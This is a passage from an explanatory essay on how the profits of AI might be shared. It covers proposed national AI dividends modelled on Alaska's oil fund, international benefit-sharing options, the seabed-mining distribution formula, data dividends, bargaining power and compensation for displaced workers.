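At the GovAI seminar, the economist Daniel Susskind worried that a dividend could weaken social solidarity, which depends partly on people feeling that everyone else is contributing. Altman agreed that income was only half the solution. Gale replied that people in basic income studies seem to work only slightly less, and that the benefits of food and shelter are much more important.

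### What Alaska's dividend shows

Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-funded investment fund since 1982. The state originally wanted to pay adults more for each year they had lived there, partly to reward their contributions to the state. The US Supreme Court struck down that plan in *Zobel v. Williams* (1982), and Alaska switched to equal payments. Children also qualify, so larger families get more, whereas Altman's plan would pay only adults.

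The best-known study of the dividend's effect on work is by the economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu, who compared Alaska with a weighted combination of similar states. They found no effect on overall employment, though part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. Some people probably worked less, but dividend spending also seems to have created jobs in local businesses. That spending might create fewer jobs in an economy where AI could do the extra work. Alaska's payments are also too small to show what people would do with $13,500 a year.

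Alaska's dividend has been popular but unstable. According to the findings in the U.S. Senate bill, it was $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. The 2022 figure included a one-off energy payment, but most of the later fall was a political choice. Since 2016, Alaska's politicians have set the dividend in the state budget, where it competes with schools and other services for money, instead of following the formula in state law. Sanders's bill would create similar competition for money in Congress.

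Nolan also notes that Alaska's fund has relatively straightforward assets. A national fund, by contrast, might own shares in AI companies that have never traded on a stock exchange, so nobody would know exactly what the shares were worth.

### When AI could pay for a basic income

The computer scientist Aran Nayebi modelled in 2025 how capable AI would have to be before its profits could pay for a basic income costing 11% of GDP. For the United States, that is about $3.4 trillion a year, roughly the same as Altman's fund. In the model, AI replaces labour in a growing range of tasks, and the government receives a fixed 15% of the resulting profits. Nayebi found that AI would need to be about five or six times as productive as existing automation, even if no new jobs appeared. Raising the government's share to about a third would halve the productivity required.

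More competition would raise the threshold, because companies that have to cut prices earn less profit for the public to share. This could be awkward for Sanders's commission, which would have to both promote competition between AI companies and manage the fund that pays the dividend. Customers would benefit from lower prices, but people who had lost their jobs might prefer a larger dividend.

Saffron Huang and Sam Manning, who research the social effects of AI, argued in *Noema* magazine in 2025 for spreading the benefits of AI in advance instead of relying on redistribution later. Bargaining theory gives one reason to agree. Workers can put pressure on companies and governments today partly because the economy needs their labour. If AI removes that need, they may have a weaker fallback just when they want more of the profits. People who already own company shares would have a legal right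 to part of those profits, though a government could still change the law.

### The risks of a public stake

Futurism criticised OpenAI's proposal for tying people's welfare to the tech industry's booms and busts. OpenAI's fund could reduce this risk by also investing in other companies. Sanders's fund would start with only AI companies, and its payout would depend on its average value over a single year, whereas Alaska uses a five-year average. If AI shares fell by half and stayed there, the $1,000 payment would soon fall to about $500. Sanders's office points out that the federal government wouldn't bear the losses, since it would have paid nothing for the shares, but households that relied on the payments would still lose income.

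Taking some of this risk may be reasonable. If the dividend is meant to insure people against losing their jobs to AI, it should be largest when AI is doing well, and a fund full of AI shares would often pay the most then. This insurance would fail if AI replaced many workers but competition kept profits low.

A government that owns AI companies may regulate them differently. In *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, Kimball (2026) objects that the government would have an incentive to make sure they never fail. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) warns that a fund might protect them from regulation and competition. Voters could share this incentive, because a safety rule that reduced the value of Sanders's fund by 10% would cost each American about $100 a year.

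Sanders's bill would bar the fund from bailing out failing AI companies, though Congress could still pay for a bailout with other money. The fund's commissioners couldn't own shares in AI companies. The directors it appointed could put public safety and workers' welfare ahead of profit, but whenever they gave up profit, the fund would have less to pay out, so the public might have to choose between a larger dividend and more control.

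Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, reply that critics of public stakes overlook their "civic dividends". By contrast, David Sacks, who previously led AI policy at the White House, warns that direct government ownership of AI could lead to a surveillance system that gives citizens a social credit score, as quoted by 鲍 in *美国版“AI全民红利”？*, a Chinese news report on the American plans. Giving shares directly to individuals, as Altman suggested, would avoid putting so many shareholder votes in the government's hands. But voters would still have an interest in high share prices, and Altman accepted that the government would have to balance this against goals such as protecting the environment.

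All of these plans also leave out most of the world. The findings in Sanders's bill state that AI wealth "must benefit humanity", but its payments would go to people in the United States. If an American novelist and a Kenyan novelist both had books in the training data, only the American would receive a dividend. When a participant at the GovAI seminar asked about poorer countries, Altman said that the world would eventually need a global solution. Gale expected that, until then, the United States and Europe would attract resources because they were ahead in AI.

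## International benefit sharing and the dispute over who has a claim

Altman expected a global solution eventually, and it could involve much more than money. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) describes three motives for sharing AI's benefits across borders. The first is to speed up growth in low- and middle-income countries. The second is "technological self-determination", a country's ability to develop and regulate technology in line with its own values and interests. The third is geopolitical, since leading AI states may want allies, customers or support for safety rules.

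A government's motive affects what it would want to share. If the aim is to reduce poverty, cash has an advantage because people can spend it on whatever they need most. Chips and training do more for self-determination. A state that wants influence may prefer to offer access to its models, since it can cut off a recipient that stops cooperating.

### Resources, access or profits

Sharing the resources behind AI, such as computing power, data and skilled engineers, could help countries build systems for their own languages and industries. Dennis and colleagues suggest pooling computing power, much as European countries pooled money for the physics laboratory CERN, or subsidising cloud computing. But each resource is much less useful without the others. A country needs engineers to use the chips, for example, and reportedly only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India stayed there in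 2022. Sharing these resources could also increase the risks from AI, because people could use the same chips to develop weapons, and more competition to build the most advanced systems might lead developers to skip safety tests.

Access to finished models spares recipients the cost of developing them, but price is one obstacle. In January 2025, a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, which was at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. AI companies could charge less there, but customers in rich countries might disguise their location to get the lower price. About a third of the world's population also lacks reliable internet access. And a country that builds its public services on a foreign model is in a weak position if the provider threatens to withdraw it.

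Sharing profits avoids most of these problems. Companies could pay people directly, governments could tax AI profits and spend more on foreign aid, or an international body could buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends. The main difficulty is getting anyone to pay. Only five of 31 rich donor countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7% of national income in 2023.

Dennis and colleagues also consider whether benefit sharing might be redundant, since AI is getting cheaper and people in most countries can already download capable models. This is a reasonable objection to subsidising access but a much weaker one to sharing profits, because customers who pay low prices still own no part of the company.

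### Sharing in return for safety

A leading state might share benefits to get something in return. It could offer money or access to countries that accept safety rules, much as the American "Atoms for Peace" programme promoted peaceful uses of nuclear technology while trying to limit its dangers. As in the race model of the Windfall Clause, sharing the gains could also make a race less dangerous. But sharing the technology itself could make the race worse, because a country too far behind to compete might decide it now has a chance.

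Some countries would want much more than others in return for cooperating. A country without an AI industry gives up little by agreeing not to build dangerous models, so modest aid might be enough. A rival with its own frontier programme would probably want some control over the most powerful systems before it stopped. It would also have to believe that the leader would keep its promises afterwards. Small, reversible steps could build trust, but they might not help if AI gave the leader such a large military advantage that it could break those promises without fear of retaliation.

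Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, worry that deals of this kind would further concentrate power in the United States and China, leaving poorer countries to choose between two suppliers and that "sharing" might make them dependent. They point out that countries supplying genetic resources for medical research rarely benefit much from the resulting products. Their criticism seems strongest for access to models, which a provider can withdraw at any time. A donor has less leverage over a country through money it has already paid, though a country that relies on next year's payment is still vulnerable.

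Government-funded programmes are small and don't share profits. In 2024 the United States pledged $100m for AI training and access in developing countries, which is less than two cents per person in those countries. In 2023 Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and African partners committed £80m to AI projects in Africa. At the UN, countries agreed in 2024 to hold a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and the General Assembly established it in August 2025. It is a forum for discussion and has no fund to distribute.

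### Equal shares for whom?

If governments agreed to share profits, they would still have to decide who has a claim. Equality is the simplest answer, but the result depends heavily on whether each person or each state gets an equal share. If the UN's 193 members divided the $488bn windfall from the earlier example equally, each would get about $2.5bn, which is around $250,000 per person in Tuvalu and less than $2 per person in India.

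The best argument for paying states equally is that they sign treaties, have equal votes in many international bodies, and would have to approve any scheme. This explains why small states could demand equal shares, but it doesn't show that someone in Tuvalu has a claim more than 100,000 times as large as someone in India. If the reason for sharing is that AI affects everyone, it is more natural to divide the money equally among people than among states.

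If the sums are large, a foreign body that pays individuals directly is making a major decision about how to distribute money within another country. Paying the government instead respects its authority, but officials may steal the money or use it to reward supporters. A compromise would be to base each country's total on its population and let its government decide how to distribute the money, provided the government publishes where it goes.

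Citizenship is a third possible unit. A government can defend a dividend for its own citizens by arguing that they pay for the courts, roads and schools that AI companies use. That argument would justify giving citizens something first, but it less clearly justifies excluding everyone else, particularly when the companies earn much of their profit abroad.

### Need

The main argument for favouring the poor is that the money would do them more good. Dennis and colleagues put the number of people in extreme poverty at nearly 700 million. Dividing the $488bn among them alone would give each person about $700 a year, nearly doubling the income of someone living on $2 a day.

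AI may also increase some countries' need. Many low- and middle-income countries compete in world markets by offering cheap labour, and they could lose that advantage if machines become cheaper still. In some economic models, rich countries gain more from AI, or gain sooner, though the evidence is uncertain.

One objection to the argument from need is that poverty doesn't explain why AI companies in particular should pay. A person's need is the same whether the money comes from an AI company, an oil company or ordinary taxpayers. Someone who accepts the argument should probably support more foreign aid now, before any windfall. The windfall matters because it would make a very large transfer affordable, and because a company may be more willing to promise money it doesn't yet have.

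### A formula that combines equality and need

Governments have already tried to write a formula for a similar problem. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea declares that deep seabed minerals outside any country's jurisdiction are the "common heritage of mankind". It requires the International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining there, to share the financial benefits fairly and give particular consideration to developing countries. Common ownership suggests basing each country's share on its population, but the consideration for developing countries suggests giving poor ones more than that.

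The International Seabed Authority's *Equitable Sharing of Financial and Other Economic Benefits from Deep-Sea Mining* (2022) sets out a way to combine them. Each member country gets a score:

score = √(*P* × *M* / *G*)

Here *P* is the country's share of the members' total population, *G* is its national income per head, and *M* is the average income per head across all members. A country's share of the money is its score divided by the sum of all scores. Population and relative income have equal weight. A country with four times another's population gets twice as much, and so does a country with a quarter of another's income.

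The table applies the published shares to a pool of $250m a year, an illustrative figure that the consultant Cooper uses in *A Framework for the Common Heritage Fund*.

| Country | Share of members' population | Income per head | Share of the money | Payment from $250m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 20.51% | $1,916 | 7.23% | $18.1m |
| DR Congo | 1.25% | $500 | 3.50% | $8.8m |
| China | 21.23% | $9,320 | 3.34% | $8.4m |
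| Somalia | 0.22% | $107 | 3.19% | $8.0m |
| Monaco | Under 0.001% | $180,859 | 0.0001% | $250 |

The Authority tested this formula against two others and found that it produced the most welfare and the least inequality. An earlier version, without the square root, would have given India almost 28% of the money.

However, the square root has the odd effect of favoring people in less populous countries. A person in Somalia would get about 40 times as much as a person in India, although average income in India is only about 18 times as high. The rest of the difference comes from Somalia's much smaller population. If a country split into two equal halves, their combined score would be about 41% higher than the original country's. The formula is therefore a compromise between counting people and counting states, as well as between equality and need.

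In the earlier three-country example, it would give $6.5bn to the richest country, $22.5bn to the middle one and $71bn to the poorest. If utility is logarithmic, this split achieves about three-quarters of the welfare gain from giving the poorest country everything, compared with two-thirds for equal payments per person.

No country has yet received money under the formula. Greenpeace (2026), which opposes deep-sea mining, noted that the International Seabed Authority had not approved a single commercial mining contract. The Authority's Finance Committee called the formula a useful starting point in 2023. According to the Authority's *Report of the Finance Committee* (2026), the committee was still discussing in July whether to distribute the money directly or through a Common Heritage Fund.

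Cooper designed such a fund for the Authority. It would use a version of the formula, adjusted for countries' vulnerability to shocks, to cap what each country could receive. Countries would then apply for grants, mainly for ocean science and training. One reason for choosing grants is that direct payments would be tiny. Even with $250m to share, India would get just over one cent per person. Greenpeace expects developing countries to receive "meagre, token payments".

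An AI windfall could create the opposite problem. If the same formula distributed $488bn, Somalia would receive about $15.6bn a year, roughly ten times its national income on the figures in the table. Few governments could spend that much well, and people would have reason to fight for control of the payments. A scheme of this size would probably need to pay individuals directly, limit each country's annual payment, or save much of the money for later.

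### Contribution

Seabed minerals existed before anyone worked to extract them, so they are fairly easy to treat as common property. AI is different because many identifiable people helped make it. Writers and internet users produced training data, low-paid workers labelled it, researchers published the methods, and miners extracted the metals in the chips. Companies paid only some of these people. The best argument from contribution is that profits partly reflect work the companies got for free.

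In *Mapping the Potential and Pitfalls of "Data Dividends"*, Vincent, Li and colleagues (2019) simulated what would happen if companies paid people according to how much their data improved a model. They used ten datasets, including product reviews, medical records and pictures of clothing. For each item of data, they estimated how much the model's errors would change without it. They then tried several ways of turning these estimates into payments.

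The results varied widely. Where each person had supplied one item, raising all the estimates by the same amount until none was negative gave almost everyone a similar payout. When harmful items earned nothing, or earned as much as equally influential helpful ones, some sets of payouts had a Gini index of around 80, on a scale from 0, where everyone gets the same, to 100, where one person gets everything. The index for American incomes was 39.1. In one case, a small group earned 25 to 50 times the average.

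Some methods also produced large gaps between groups. In a dataset on adult incomes, the median man received 2.5 times as much as the median woman under one method. For Amazon and Yelp reviews, where some people had written far more than others, payouts were very unequal even under the most egalitarian method. But when Vincent and colleagues added up each reviewer's helpful and harmful effects before applying that method, the Gini index fell to 1.6 or less.

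The simulations used simple classification models, so the exact figures may not carry over to today's language models, and the estimates were less reliable for the neural network. Still, the simulations are good evidence that "pay people for their data" isn't a complete proposal, because two schemes could both be described as rewarding contribution and still pay the same person very different amounts.

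A public data trust would avoid some of this difficulty. The trust would license data to AI developers and receive a percentage of their revenue, which it could spend on behalf of everyone who contributed. Agriculture offers a partial precedent. Countries give plant breeders access to seeds from their national gene banks, and companies that patent products made from this material pay into a fund for developing countries. Cooper notes that the fund is still fairly small.

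Workers and suppliers who have already been paid have a less obvious claim. A mining company that sold copper at the market price would normally have no right to a share of what the buyer later earned. To claim more, it would have to argue that the price was unfair, for example because it had no real alternative or because the mine damaged the surrounding area. People who label data for very low wages would have to make the same kind of argument.

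A deeper problem with measuring contribution is that the result can depend largely on bargaining position. Suppose an AI developer needs a mineral to earn $110bn, and any one of ten countries could supply all of it. The Shapley value gives the developer $100bn and each country $1bn, because the developer can replace any one country. If the ten countries formed a cartel and counted as a single party, their combined share would rise from $10bn to $55bn for supplying exactly the same mineral.

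### Bargaining power

Wiaterek and Snoeij want poorer countries to use such bargaining positions. Their main example is India, which hosted the February 2026 AI summit. India is the largest market open to foreign technology companies and was OpenAI's second-largest market when they wrote. It could demand computing power or access to frontier models in return for letting these companies operate on good terms. The strongest argument for dividing gains by bargaining power is that the deal is more likely to last, since each party would do worse by leaving.

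The United States never joined the Law of the Sea Convention, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up American permits for mining the international seabed. An AI agreement that ignored American or Chinese interests could fail in the same way, with a powerful country staying out and acting on its own.

The countries with the greatest need usually have the least to bargain with. Somalia would do well under the seabed formula, but it could do little to obstruct an AI company. Researchers who published their methods may have contributed a great deal, but they also have little leverage because they can't take the knowledge back.

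Rewarding bargaining power also gives countries a reason to make threats. Suppose two countries can earn $30bn by cooperating and nothing from the project otherwise. The Nash solution gives each $15bn. If the stronger country can impose trade restrictions that would cost the other $10bn, it gets $20bn and the other gets $10bn, even if it never imposes them. Dennis and colleagues describe a similar tactic, in which a leading state introduces new controls on technology and then offers to relax them as a form of "benefit sharing". A weaker state might respond by starting a dangerous AI project so that others will pay it to stop.

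### Compensation before division

All these rules treat the windfall as a gain to be divided. If AI also makes some people worse off, part of the windfall may be needed to compensate them. Suppose AI earns $100bn for a world of a billion people, but ten million workers each lose $6,000 in wages. An equal division gives everyone $100 and leaves those workers $5,900 worse off. Compensating them first would cost $60bn. Everyone would then receive $40 from the remainder, and nobody would have lost money overall.

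The seabed rules include a limited version of this idea. After paying its running costs, the Authority must put part of its revenue into a fund for developing countries whose mining exports suffer because of seabed mining, before it can share the rest. A study for the Authority identified 13 countries likely to suffer most but did not estimate how much they would need. A rich country with the same losses would get nothing, so even this compensation depends partly on need.

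The usual objection is that people have no right to protection from competition. Electric lighting ruined candle makers, and few people think the power companies owed them their old incomes. Workers would also struggle to prove that they lost their jobs because of AI and not because of a recession or bad management. These points count against full compensation for every loss, but they are less convincing if AI replaces workers across most of the economy at once, because those workers may no longer be able to find other jobs.

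Past automation suggests that such losses can last. Dennis and colleagues cite research attributing more than half of the change in American wage inequality between 1980 and 2020 to automation that reduced workers' wages. Paying everyone who falls below a certain income, whatever the cause, would avoid having to prove that AI was responsible, and would make compensation look much more like ordinary need-based policy.

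The earlier argument that everyone should receive compensation because AI could endanger everyone seems to favour equal payments. But people in poor countries may have a larger claim, since their governments have less money to prevent a disaster or respond to it. The payments would have to come before any disaster, because people who die in it can't be compensated afterwards. Accepting a small annual payment is also not the same as agreeing to the risk. Nor does the claim depend on the company making a profit. A developer that endangered everyone and then went bankrupt would have wronged people just as much as one that earned trillions, so a scheme that pays only out of windfalls would leave some of the most reckless companies owing nothing.
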